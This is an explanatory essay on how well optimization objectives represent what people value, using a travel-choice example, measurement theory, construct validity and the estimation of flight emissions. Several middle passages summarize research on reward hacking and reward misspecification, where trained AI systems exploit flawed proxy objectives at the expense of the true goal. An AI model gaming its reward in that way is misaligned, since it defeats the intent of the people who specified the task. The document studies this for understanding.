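# Representational adequacy in optimization: when the quantity an algorithm optimizes can be measured and when it cannot

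## What does an algorithm optimize, and when does its objective represent what people value?

Optimization is the search for the option that scores best on a formula. Delivery firms use it to plan routes and investment funds use it to choose shares. Machine learning also relies on it, since training a model means adjusting its numbers until its errors on a set of examples are as small as possible. The method became prominent during the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began using it to plan wood production and allocate air forces under limited budgets (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023, *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*).

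An algorithm's objective contains only what somebody has put into it. Odile Bellenguez, a professor at IMT Atlantique in Nantes, observes in CNRS News' *Optimisation and ethics* (2025) that the "best route" on a satnav can be the fastest, the shortest or the cheapest, and that somebody has to choose which. The article also describes how optimizing air fares kept costs down for passengers and drew travellers away from lower-carbon transport. A flight's effect on the climate is much harder to put into a formula than its fare, so a program that finds the cheapest trip can still return a bad one.

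"Representational adequacy" describes how well a formula represents what people value. The literature has no single term for this, and writers speak of misspecified objectives, imperfect proxies or misalignment, depending on their field.

### Options, objective, constraint and optimum

An optimization problem starts from a set of options: four trips, ten thousand delivery routes, all possible settings of a model. The objective function is the formula that gives each option a score. When the score should be as small as possible, as with a price, the formula is a cost function. A constraint is a condition that every permitted option must meet, however well it scores, such as arrival before six in the evening. The optimum is the permitted option with the best score. With X for the set of permitted options, x for any one of them and f for the cost function, the whole problem fits on one line:

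choose x in X to minimize f(x)

Laufer and colleagues write the constraints out separately: maximize f(x) subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 and hⱼ(x) = 0, where x is a list of numbers describing the decision. The two forms are equivalent because maximizing a score is the same as minimizing its negative.

The solution can depend on whether a value enters as a constraint or as part of the objective. A constraint separates permitted options from forbidden ones but gives no reason to prefer one permitted option to another, so optimal solutions tend to lie at its edge. Laufer and colleagues describe a housing developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats and otherwise maximizes profit. The optimal plan may well contain exactly the minimum. When a value is the whole objective, nothing else counts, so a car optimized only for safety would stay parked.

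### A failed search and a bad formula

A bad result can come from the search. Most real problems have too many options to check one by one, so programs take shortcuts. Some stop at a local optimum, an option that is better than all similar options but worse than a less similar one. Others use an approximation algorithm, which guarantees only that the score is within a stated factor of the best possible. Better methods or more computing power can fix these failures.

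A perfect search can also return a bad result if f represents the target value badly. The target value is what the people concerned care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. If somebody can produce a permitted option with a lower f than the one the program returned, the search failed. If nobody can, and people still have good reason to reject the result, the formula is at fault, and a faster computer will not produce a better trip.

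This distinction can blur in practice because a solver sometimes replaces a hard problem with an easier one. This step, known as relaxation, can change both the permitted options and the objective, so the program may find the exact optimum of a formula that nobody meant to use. AI researchers draw a similar distinction between "outer alignment", which is whether the objective is well specified, and "inner alignment", which is whether a system's behaviour matches a well-specified objective. Representational adequacy is a matter of outer alignment.

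An algorithm's computation cannot reveal that its objective function is a poor measure of what its designers want. In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) describes objective functions as proxies for the true objective, and adds that from the system's "point of view" (the inverted commas are his) the proxy is identical to the true objective. In his example of image recognition, the designers want correct labels on pictures that the model has never seen. Training instead uses the probability, given the data, that the predicted label equals the true one, together with a loss function that measures how far off a prediction is. When the loss is close to zero, training has succeeded by the only standard the program contains, but whether the designers got what they wanted depends on how good the proxy was. Similarly,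 a trip planner set to minimize price stores no second quantity by which the cheapest trip could turn out to be a poor one. LaCroix quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

LaCroix thinks the root of the trouble is missing information. He treats the relation between people and AI systems as a principal-agent problem, the economists' term for what can go wrong when one party acts on another's behalf. In the standard economic model, a principal with full information could write a contract that gets even an agent with different aims to do exactly what the principal wants, so a difference in aims does no damage by itself. Missing information is a good explanation of why formulas fall short, because a traveller rarely tells the program everything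 that matters. But the formula is still important, because what the traveller does tell the program can change the choice only if it enters f or the constraints. LaCroix also considers it "vanishingly unlikely" that people can specify the correct objective function for an AI system, if there is one.

### Four trips and four cost functions

An invented example shows how much depends on the formula. A traveller can choose among four trips to the same city.

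| Trip | Price (euros) | Time (hours) | CO2 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one-stop flight | 60 | 7 | 210 |
| B, direct flight | 90 | 4.5 | 130 |
| C, train | 120 | 7 | 10 |
| D, coach | 70 | 15 | 35 |

The simplest cost function is the price. The second adds a carbon charge of 200 euros a tonne, or 20 cents a kilogram. The third also adds travel time at 10 euros an hour. The fourth triples the carbon figure for the two flights, to account roughly for the warming effects of flying other than CO2. For the direct flight, the third cost function gives 90 euros for the ticket, 26 for carbon and 45 for time, for a total of 161 euros.

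| Cost function | A | B | C | D | Optimum | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | **60** | 90 | 120 | 70 | A | Time, all climate effects, comfort |
| Price + carbon | 102 | 116 | 122 | **77** | D | Time, flights' other warming effects, comfort |
| Price + carbon + time | 172 | **161** | 192 | 227 | B | Flights' other warming effects, comfort |
| Price + carbon (flights tripled) + time | 256 | 213 | **192** | 227 | C | Comfort, the risk of a missed connection, noise near the airport |

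Each trip is the best choice in exactly one row. The options are the same in every row, and a program can quickly check all four trips and find the best one, so the result changes only because the cost function does. Calling a trip "optimal" therefore means very little unless the cost function is named. Laufer and colleagues make the more general point that any decision can be optimal given the right objective and a narrow enough set of options, so calling a decision optimal cannot justify it.

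### Adequacy as a loss

The four rows differ in how well they serve the traveller, and a definition can express by how much. Let V(x) be the target value of option x, with higher numbers for better options. Call the best option by V x_V, and the option that the algorithm returns, the best by f, x_f. Then

loss = V(x_V) − V(x_f)

The loss is how much worse the result is, in terms of what people care about, because the program chose by the formula f instead of by V. It is zero when the option that scores best on f is as good as any other available option. The smaller the loss, the more adequate the formula.

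Suppose the fourth cost function captures everything this traveller cares about. The train, at 192 euros, is then the best trip. A search by price returns the one-stop flight, which costs 256 euros under the fourth function, a loss of 64 euros. Searching by price plus carbon returns the coach, a loss of 35 euros, and adding time returns the direct flight, a loss of 21 euros. Real travellers have no function that is known to capture everything they care about. The definition therefore specifies what we would want to know about a formula, but not how to measure it. Where people can rank options but cannot put numbers on them, it can show that there is a loss without determining its size.

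Operations research has a close formal match. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study programs that predict costs, such as the travel time on each road, and then pick the option with the lowest predicted cost. They measure how bad a prediction is by the true cost of the chosen option minus the lowest true cost available. This loss is cᵀw*(ĉ) − z*(c), where c is the true costs, ĉ is the predicted costs, w*(ĉ) is the decision that looks best under the predictions, and z*(c) is the lowest true cost. Doubling every prediction leaves the loss unchanged because the program still picks the same option. Their problem is easier than the traveller's in one respect, because past data contain the true costs, while nobody has a comparable record of what a quiet journey or a stable climate was worth.

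Under this definition, a more complete formula can be less adequate. Suppose the traveller's real concerns matched the third cost function, with no allowance for the flights' other warming effects. The direct flight would then be best, at 161. A search by price alone returns the one-stop flight, at 172, which is 11 worse. A search by price plus carbon returns the coach, at 227, which is 66 worse, even though the traveller cares about carbon and the formula measures it correctly. Both searches ignore travel time. That did little damage in the search by price alone, because the cheapest trip took a tolerable seven hours, but adding the carbon charge moved the choice to a fifteen-hour trip.

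### The same formula on different options

The same formula can be adequate for one set of options and inadequate for another. Suppose the formula is price plus carbon plus time, and the fourth row is again the truth. If only the train and the coach are running, the formula correctly selects the train. If the one-stop flight becomes available, the formula selects that flight, the worst of the three, at a loss of 64. If the direct flight becomes available too, the formula selects it instead, and the loss falls to 21. If the train then sells out, the direct flight is the best trip left, so the loss is zero.

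Something similar can happen to AI systems trained on human ratings. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned score as a mixture, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer and s is an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. In a small example in its appendix, training on such a score lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the score looked predictive in the training data.

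Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a stricter test than the loss defined above. They call a proxy and a true objective "hackable" if any option is better than another by the proxy but worse by the true objective. In their example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen passes the test. A proxy that rewards only the attic fails, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, a proxy can safely leave things out if all of them together matter less than any single thing it includes. In the trip example, leaving out travel time breaks this rule, because the difference in time between the fastest and slowest trips is worth 105 euros, while ticket prices differ by at most 60 euros.

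The result again depends on the set of options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the two main theorems of Skalse and colleagues and corrects one of them. The options in these theorems are policies, which are rules for how a system acts in each situation. For a finite set of policies, under a mild technical condition, every true objective has a proxy that passes the test, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently from the true objective. If the set allows small adjustments in every direction, any proxy that passes and is not constant must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does.

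Whether this is a problem depends on how the algorithm searches. Skalse and colleagues chose a strict test because a system that learns by trial and error often stops short of the optimum, so any wrongly ordered pair might matter. An algorithm that reliably finds the best option only needs an objective that ranks the right option first. With the train sold out, minimizing the third cost function selects the direct flight, which is the right trip, even though the function wrongly ranks the one-stop flight above the coach. That error affects the choice only if the direct flight sells out as well.

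### Why the top of the ranking matters most

Under many definitions, an adequate objective must do more than identify the best option. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts an objective as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, and defines a "proxy gap" as the difference between the true score and the proxy score. For an algorithm that returns one option, both measures can indicate a problem even when the algorithm chooses correctly. If the fourth cost function assigned the coach a cost of 500 euros instead of 227, the gap would be enormous, but the traveller would still get the train.

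Elmachtoub and Grigas give a sharper example. Two roads join the same two points, and a forecaster has twenty observations of each road's cost under different conditions. The true costs follow curves, but the forecaster must predict each road's cost with a straight line. The lines that fit the data best cross in the wrong place, so the driver takes the more expensive road over a range of conditions. Another pair of lines lies far from the data but crosses in the right place, and it selects the better road for all twenty observations.

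So f can be badly wrong about poor options without harm, as long as it still scores them as poor. An error is dangerous when it ranks a poor option first, as the low carbon figure did for the one-stop flight when the direct flight was not on sale.

Work on language models supports this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses training against a reward model, which predicts how people would score an answer. In its analysis, errors among high-scoring answers count much more than errors among low-scoring ones. When the errors are among high-scoring answers, results can look acceptable while the trained model stays close to its starting point, but they collapse as it moves away. *Whether or Where?* (2026) considers the simpler method of generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Two proxies that differ only on a small fraction of answers at the top of the range have almost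 the same overall accuracy, yet one can lead to good choices and the other to bad ones. This result shows only that such cases are possible. In the paper's tests on the PPE data set, the proxies that failed on top answers also had low overall accuracy, so low overall accuracy is still a useful warning, though high overall accuracy is weaker evidence that a proxy will lead to good choices.

### Three kinds of shortfall

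*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) traces the standard case of misaligned AI to an objective that is "poorly or incompletely defined". An incomplete objective omits a value, while a poor one may measure a value badly or trade it off against the others at the wrong rate. If we again treat the fourth cost function as the true one, each of these errors can lead the algorithm to choose the wrong trip.

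If the objective is price plus carbon, it omits travel time, and the algorithm chooses the coach, which leaves the traveller 35 euros worse off. Laufer and colleagues stress that an omission can be careless or deliberate. Their example is a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles and ends up with a factory that has dangerous conditions. The formula is the same whether or not the company knew about those conditions, so we can't tell from the formula alone who is to blame.

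Even with time included, the formula understates the flights' climate harm because it counts only their CO2. The traveller gets the direct flight and loses 21. One can call this a measurement error if climate harm is a single value, or an omission if each warming effect is a separate item, but the remedy is the same.

A wrong rate is the hardest error to spot, because the formula includes everything that matters and every measurement is right. If the fourth cost function values the traveller's time at 5 euros an hour instead of 10, the coach comes to 152 euros and the train to 157, so the program returns the coach. A traveller whose time is worth 10 euros an hour is then 35 euros worse off than on the train. How to choose such weights is a separate problem.

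Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort flawed objectives in a similar way. A misweighted objective includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when a traffic controller gives too little weight to the acceleration that increases carbon emissions. An "ontological" error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as average speed for commuting time. An error of "scope" measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion into local streets. These categories match the three shortfalls only loosely. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic policy that ignores political cost as an ontological error, for instance, although it is plainly an omission.

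They also tested the effects of such errors by building nine flawed objectives for four simulated tasks (traffic, pandemic response, blood-sugar control and an Atari game), training systems on them and scoring the results by the true objective. The true score fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in four of the five with other errors. Nine cases are too few to show that wrong weights do less harm than the other errors, and in the Atari game, one wrong weight counted here as harmless lowered the true score after longer training.

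## What makes a quantity measurable?

A cost function can include both a trip's price and its comfort as numbers, but the two numbers may not carry the same kind of information. Laufer and colleagues observe that optimization researchers mostly study methods of solving problems, and take for granted that the quantities in those problems are well defined and measurable. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about what measurability requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the representational theory of measurement as the most influential mathematical answer. The psychologists David Krantz, Duncan Luce and Amos Tversky and the philosopher Patrick Suppes set out this theory from 1971 onwards. In it, measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things.

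### Laying rods end to end

Length is the standard example. Anyone can compare two rods without using numbers, by laying them side by side with one end aligned and looking at which sticks out. Anyone can also join two rods end to end to make a longer one. Write a ≻ b when rod a is longer than rod b, and a∘b for the rod that results from joining them. A measure of length is then a function φ that gives each rod a positive number such that

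φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when a ≻ b

φ(a∘b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

The first condition requires longer rods to have larger numbers, and the second requires the number for two rods joined end to end to be the sum of their separate numbers. To find the numbers, one picks a rod as the unit, makes copies of it and lays them end to end. If a table is longer than 48 copies and shorter than 49, its length is between 48 and 49 units, and a smaller unit narrows the range. The centimetre marks on a ruler show where copies of a one-centimetre rod would end.

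The procedure works only if rods satisfy certain axioms, which Luce and Suppes state in *Representational Measurement Theory*. The order in which rods are joined must not matter. If one rod is at least as long as another, it must remain so after the same piece is added to both. A rod joined to a copy of itself must be longer than the rod alone, and enough copies of even the shortest rod, joined together, must reach as far as any other rod.

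A representation theorem shows that a function φ with the required properties exists if the comparisons satisfy the axioms. A uniqueness theorem shows how much choice of φ remains. For length, any two suitable functions differ only by a positive constant factor, so choosing a unit fixes all the other numbers. Converting metres to feet therefore takes a single multiplication, and a rod that is twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

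Most of these axioms are empirical claims that an experiment can refute. *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) describes a hearing experiment in which listeners heard two sounds and then produced a third sound with the average loudness of the two. The result depended consistently on which sound came first, so the listeners' "averaging" cannot correspond to the arithmetic average, which does not depend on order.

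Comfort raises a more basic difficulty, because nobody can join two comforts end to end. The physicist Norman Campbell concluded for this reason that intensities of sensation cannot be measured fundamentally, that is, without first measuring something else. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that measurement does not require joining if two factors jointly determine an ordering. Suppose a traveller finds five hours in a noisy carriage exactly as bad as seven hours in a quiet one, and seven hours in the noisy carriage as bad as eight and a half in the quiet one. If noise and time contribute separately to discomfort, going from five hours to seven adds as much discomfort as going from seven to eight and a half, since each increase offsets the same change of carriage. More such comparisons would give a series of equal steps, like the marks on a ruler.

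For this traveller, the later hours are worse than the earlier ones, so a cost function that assigns 10 euros to every hour is inaccurate. The only judgments the method needs are "worse" and "equally bad", but it also requires the two factors to act separately. They don't if, for example, noise bothers the traveller only after the sixth hour. The change of carriage is then worth different amounts on different trips, so it cannot serve as a unit of measurement.

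### Scale types and the arithmetic they permit

Uniqueness theorems differ in how much freedom they leave in choosing the numbers that represent a quantity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens had already sorted scales by this freedom in 1946, according to which changes to the numbers lose no information.

| Scale | Permitted change to the numbers | Comparisons that survive it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
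| Ordinal | Any change that keeps their order | Which of two is greater | Mohs hardness of minerals, comfort grades |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Also which of two differences or averages is greater | Celsius temperature, clock times |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Also how many times greater one is than another | Price, duration, kilograms of CO2 |

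Stevens's list also has a nominal scale, whose numbers only name things, as bus route numbers do. Counts, such as the number of times a passenger changes trains, are at the other extreme, because their numbers cannot be transformed at all without misstating the count.

Because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of about 1.6. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 30 to 60 °C is three times the step from 20 to 30 °C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Clock times also have an arbitrary zero, so a train at 16:00 does not leave twice as late as one at 08:00. But the eight hours between them are a duration, and durations have meaningful ratios.

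How much of this an algorithm needs depends on the objective function. If one quantity is the whole objective, an ordering is enough. Replacing each ticket price with its square, or with its rank from 1 to 4, still leaves the one-stop flight as the cheapest trip. If the formula averages a quantity or adds it to another, the sizes of the gaps between values matter too. They also matter for comparing losses, because showing that one miss was worse than two others combined requires at least an interval scale for the target value.

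### Averaging comfort ratings

Two passengers rate a coastal route and an inland route using five grades, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable). The coastal route gets a 1 and a 5, and the inland route gets a 3 and a 2. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so a program that maximizes average comfort picks the coastal route.

Relabeling the five grades 1, 8, 9, 9.5 and 10 preserves their order and changes neither passenger's opinion. The coastal route now has a 1 and a 10, which average 5.5. The inland route has a 9 and an 8, which average 8.5, so the program picks the inland route. If the grades carry only an order, neither set of labels is more correct, and the passengers' answers do not determine which route has the higher average comfort. More generally, Rizza notes that anyone can manipulate an average of ordinal data at will by stretching or shrinking the gaps between labels.

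The same thing happens when comfort is one part of a larger formula. Suppose the train in the earlier example is packed and gets grade 1, the direct flight gets grade 2, and a designer extends the fourth cost function by subtracting 10 euros for each grade of comfort. The train then costs 182 euros and the flight 193. With the new labels, the train still costs 182, but the flight costs 133 and becomes the better of the two. Changing kilograms of CO2 to tonnes doesn't cause this problem, because the designer can keep every total the same by multiplying the carbon charge by a thousand. No single new weight can undo the relabelling for all five grades, because the relabelling stretched the gaps between them unevenly.

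Some rules use only the order of the ratings, so they suit an ordinal scale and give the same result under any labels that keep that order. A program that compares routes by their worst rating always picks the inland route, because its worst rating is a 2 and the coast's is a 1. A program that compares them by their best rating always picks the coast. Both rules are legitimate uses of the data, but they disagree, so the type of scale can rule out a formula without identifying the right one.

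Designers may know more than the order of the ratings but less than the exact gaps between them. Rizza discusses a proposal by the philosopher Philippi, who objects to forcing every measure into one of Stevens's types and would have researchers judge which relabellings are acceptable by their beliefs about the attribute. For instance, they might believe that each step up the scale adds no more than the step before it. The relabelling above has gaps of 7, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which fit that belief, so this extra knowledge is still not enough to compare the two routes. It does support other comparisons, such as one between the coastal route and a route with two ratings of 3. Their averages are equal under the original labels, and under any relabelling whose gaps never grow, the average of the route with two 3s is at least as high as the coastal route's.

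### The objection from error and instruments

The rods in the theory are idealized. Real comparisons miss very small differences, so b may look the same length as c, and c the same as d, even though b is visibly longer than d. No numbers can reproduce this pattern, because if φ(b) equals φ(c) and φ(c) equals φ(d), then φ(b) equals φ(d). A common objection is that the theory does little to explain how scientists handle such problems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, Frigerio and colleagues find the theory ill-suited to explaining calibration and uncertainty because it covers only the mathematical properties of scales.

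Philosophers who share this concern start from the instrument. They distinguish its reading, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement result, such as the claim that an object's mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. Getting from the reading to the result requires a model of the measuring process. Even a measuring rod's readings must be corrected for the rod's expansion in warm weather, and the correction comes from a theory of heat. Eran Tal, another critic, adds that the representational theory encourages the myth that scientists first extract an ordering from raw comparisons and only then attach numbers to it.

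Rizza agrees with much of this, including that calibration and error lie outside the mathematics and that the theory poorly describes how physicists measure. He defends the theory as a way to make explicit what content a set of numbers carries, not as a recipe for measuring. Researchers can also use it in reverse, starting from the numbers people assign to sounds and testing whether these imply consistent intervals. He thinks the theory is most needed in the social sciences, where numbers are easy to produce and manipulate. For example, multiplying two debts, written as negative numbers, correctly gives a positive number, but an accountant should not treat the result as a credit.

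The reply narrows the theory's claims, and it is convincing within those limits. The average comfort rating would be meaningless even if every passenger answered honestly and consistently. Conversely, a luggage scale that reads 10% too high satisfies both conditions for a ratio scale, but every weight it displays in kilograms is wrong. A designer therefore has to check separately whether the arithmetic is meaningful and whether the instrument is accurate.

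### Construct validity

Numbers can also be precise, repeatable and about the wrong thing. Psychologists met this problem early, because they study attributes such as anxiety that nobody can observe directly. They call their working representation of such an attribute a construct, and the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept its construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea to computational systems. They divide it into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of bias in search rankings, lists and applies to its own measure. For a booking site that computes a comfort score from legroom and the number of changes, the components would raise these questions:

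| Component | Question about the comfort score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look like a plausible measure of comfort? |
| Content validity | Does it cover everything relevant, including noise and heat? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures, such as passengers' ratings? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it mostly track something else, such as the ticket price? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related behaviour, such as booking the route again? |
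| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what is already known, for instance that crowding is unpleasant? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once travellers and operators rely on it? |

Validity differs from reliability, which is the consistency of results across repeated measurements. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) links reliability to random errors and validity to systematic ones. Averaging many readings reduces random error but not systematic error. The paper also follows Jacobs and Wallach in treating validity as a matter of degree and dependent on context. A comfort score that works well for commuters may be useless to someone in a wheelchair.

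Poor construct validity is easy to miss when the substitute has a better scale than the concept. Legroom in centimetres is on a ratio scale, which permits any arithmetic on legroom but does not put comfort on the same scale. A seat with twice the legroom is not necessarily twice as comfortable. Psychologists have similarly used hours without food in place of hunger. Hours have a true zero and equal units, but whether hunger has either is a separate empirical question.

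Recent work applies these ideas to tests of AI systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* examines the use of one language model to grade the output of others. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, and evaluations that themselves run through several automated stages. It models how validity failures compound across stages and argues that evaluation practice has given construct validity little attention. It also cites a finding by Meimandi and colleagues that evaluations of agents systematically fail to support the productivity claims based on them. The paper classes this as a matter of which dimensions the evaluations measure, which makes it a problem of content validity, like a comfort score that ignores noise.

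The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so comfort would be whatever the comfort score measures. One awkward consequence, which he accepted at the time, is that length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing light pulses are strictly two different quantities. Another is that no one could complain that a score measures comfort badly. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds instead that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the results. This gives the complaint a clear meaning, but it requires the strong assumption that comfort is a real attribute that causes the ratings.

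### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

Designers of an objective function must decide which quantities to include before they can ask how well those quantities are measured. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, describe a decision as a grid with a row for each option and a column for each attribute, where the entry xᵢⱼ records how option i performs on attribute j. They stress that analysts have to generate the attributes themselves, and should look for ones that are relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping and operational. A formula that penalized both litres of fuel and kilograms of CO2 on climate grounds would have overlapping attributes and count the same harm twice. Bell and colleagues also warn that ignoring intangibles such as anxiety or aesthetic quality can seriously distort an analysis.

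Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst and one of the book's editors, later distinguished three kinds of attribute for measuring an objective. A natural attribute is one that people already use and interpret in the same way, such as a price in euros. Where none exists, analysts can create a constructed attribute, such as a comfort scale with grades like "standing for most of the trip" and "seated but unable to work". A proxy attribute, such as legroom for comfort, measures something related to the objective instead of the objective itself.

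Keeney and Robin Gregory proposed that a good attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Legroom is unambiguous and easy to obtain, but it is not direct, because people value comfort rather than centimetres. The bare grades from 1 to 5 are more direct but ambiguous, since one passenger's 3 may be another's 4. Written descriptions reduce the ambiguity but do not make the gaps between grades equal, so a designer who averages the grades of a constructed scale has the same problem as with the coastal and inland routes.

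### Five obstacles to measurement

Sometimes a quantity goes unmeasured only because an instrument is missing. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, a delivery company plans its routes as if each truck travels a fixed number of miles per gallon, although real consumption varies with speed, traffic lights and the grade of fuel. A meter on each truck would record actual consumption. This data can solve the problem completely, so the company only has to decide whether the improvement is worth the cost.

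Other outcomes are easy to measure, but only after the decision has been made. A traveller buys a ticket before knowing whether they will make the connection. Bell and colleagues replace the single number xᵢⱼ with a probability distribution, which past records can help to estimate. If the objective averages over the possible outcomes, they must be measured on at least an interval scale. Records help less when a decision has few precedents. Planners developing the Tisza River Basin in Hungary had to choose a plan without knowing future rainfall or how interested the public would be in particular kinds of recreation.

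Some quantities can be obtained only through a model. Scientists estimate past air temperatures in places that had no thermometers by fitting a computer model of the atmosphere to readings from nearby regions. The emissions of a single airline passenger are also estimated with a model. This differs from ordinary measurement only in degree, because even a ruler reading needs a correction. Scientists can use more data to test such a model and narrow its uncertainty, but they still have to make assumptions. Models that share a mistaken assumption may agree with one another and all be wrong.

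Disputed concepts are harder to measure because people disagree about what the instrument should measure. Better income statistics, for example, will not settle whether poverty means low income, bad housing or exclusion from social life. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call ideas such as poverty and social exclusion "Ballung" concepts, because their boundaries are fuzzy and shift with context. They hold that no single number can capture such a concept without losing meaning, and recommend several measures chosen to suit the purpose.

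Some conceptual disputes do end. Temperature was at first only a rough ordering from hot to cold, and early thermometers could not establish which temperature steps were equal, because different liquids expand at different rates. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists used crude instruments to refine the concept, used the refined concept to design better instruments, and repeated the process many times. The same process might partly resolve disputes about comfort. It probably cannot fully resolve disputes about well-being because, as the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues, the validity of a well-being measure depends partly on ethical considerations, and agreement among instruments does not settle an ethical question.

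The most basic obstacle to measurement is the lack of an ordering. Even an ordinal scale requires that people can compare any two options and that their preferences never form a circle. Suppose a traveller prefers a quiet train to an ordinary one because the extra cost seems negligible, and prefers the ordinary train to the coach for the same reason, but prefers the coach to the quiet train because the combined price difference is too large. No numbers can represent these preferences, because the quiet train's number would have to be larger than itself. Asking again can show whether the circle was a mistake, but if it persists, more answers will only confirm it. There is also no complete ordering if the traveller cannot rank two of the options at all.

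Each passenger in a group may rank qualities such as quiet and speed consistently, yet their rankings may conflict. A survey can count exactly how many passengers put quiet ahead of speed, but the group also needs a voting rule to turn that count into one ranking for a shared timetable, and survey data can't determine which rule to use.

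## How far can the environmental impact of a trip be measured?

The direct flight's figure of 130 kg of CO2 in the four-trip example has to be calculated, because no instrument records it. An airline can measure the fuel a plane burns, but working out one traveller's climate damage from that takes several calculations. Some rest on measurements, some on models and some on rules that people could have set differently.

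Many booking sites, including Google Flights, Expedia and Booking.com, take their emissions figures from the Travel Impact Model. Google published the first version in 2022 and now leads the model's advisory committee together with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization.

### From fuel to one passenger's share

The model's documentation, Google's *Travel Impact Model* (2022), uses a flight from Zurich to San Francisco on a Boeing 787-9 as a worked example. The results are in kilograms of CO2-equivalent, the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect as a given mix of emissions.

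| Step | Result | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 9,369 km, plus 2.7% for detours | Past tracking data |
| Fuel | 56,440 kg | Tables of fuel use by aircraft type and distance |
| Emissions of the whole flight | 216,498 kg | Standard factors for producing and burning fuel |
| Passengers' part | 199,178 kg | A rule that divides emissions by weight, with 8% for cargo |
| One economy seat | 484 kg | A rule that divides the rest by cabin space |
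| One economy passenger | 573 kg | An assumption that 84.5% of seats are full |

The fuel figure comes from a model, but it can be checked against airlines' records. The model's tables list a 787-9 as burning 52,962 kg between take-off and landing on a trip of 5,000 nautical miles and 58,072 kg on one of 5,500, and the program interpolates linearly between the two. A real plane may fly faster, lower or in worse weather than the tables assume. The ICCT compares the estimates with actual fuel burn, and its researcher Mukhopadhaya reports a median error of 6.3% for a flight's CO2 estimate in *Contrails are back in Google Flights*. That is accurate enough for many choices. On a flight from London Gatwick to New York, for example, a typical economy passenger accounts for 466 kg, and booking sites point out an option that is 57 kg, or 12%, lower (The Business Travel Magazine, 2026). But Google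 Flights flags any flight that differs from its route's average by 6% or more, so some of the flags near that threshold probably reflect errors in the estimate.

Burning a kilogram of jet fuel produces about 3.19 kg of CO2, which depends on the chemistry of the fuel. The model adds another 0.65 kg for making and transporting the fuel. Including this is a choice, and without it the economy passenger's share would be 476 kg instead of 573 kg.

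The division of a flight's emissions among cabins is more open to dispute. On a wide-body aircraft, the model counts a business seat as four economy seats because it takes up more space. *Harmonized GHG Emission Factors for Air Travel in Germany* (Allekotte, Kräck and Kämper, 2026) multiplies the average passenger's emissions on longer flights by 0.9 for economy and 1.8 for business, a ratio of two to one. With that ratio, the economy passenger from Zurich would be responsible for 747 kg instead of 573, and the business passenger for 1,494 kg instead of 2,291. The plane burns the same fuel in both cases, and no measurement can show which ratio is right.

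A traveller's average share of a flight's impact may also differ from what her decision changes. If the plane leaves whether or not she is on it, she adds only the fuel needed to carry her weight. But if enough people switch to the train, the airline will eventually cancel flights, and the average then better reflects the effect of their choices.

Recorded data can replace some of the model's assumptions. Google's *How emissions are estimated* explains that, since July 2025, Google Flights has used the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's flight label wherever an airline has one. The label is voluntary and uses the airline's own verified data for the route. Google's train figures are much cruder. They assume the International Energy Agency's average of 19 grams per passenger-kilometre, although actual emissions vary by train and operator.

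### Contrails and nitrogen oxides

Water vapour in a plane's exhaust can freeze around soot particles and form a trail of ice crystals called a contrail. Most contrails soon disappear, but in cold, very humid air they can last for hours, spread out and trap heat. They always warm the planet at night, but by day they also reflect sunlight and may cool it. The National Academies estimate that contrails and the cloudiness they cause account for about 1.5% of the total human influence on the planet's energy balance.

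Engines also emit nitrogen oxides, which change the amounts of two greenhouse gases over months or years. The oxides warm the climate by increasing ozone and cool it by reducing methane.

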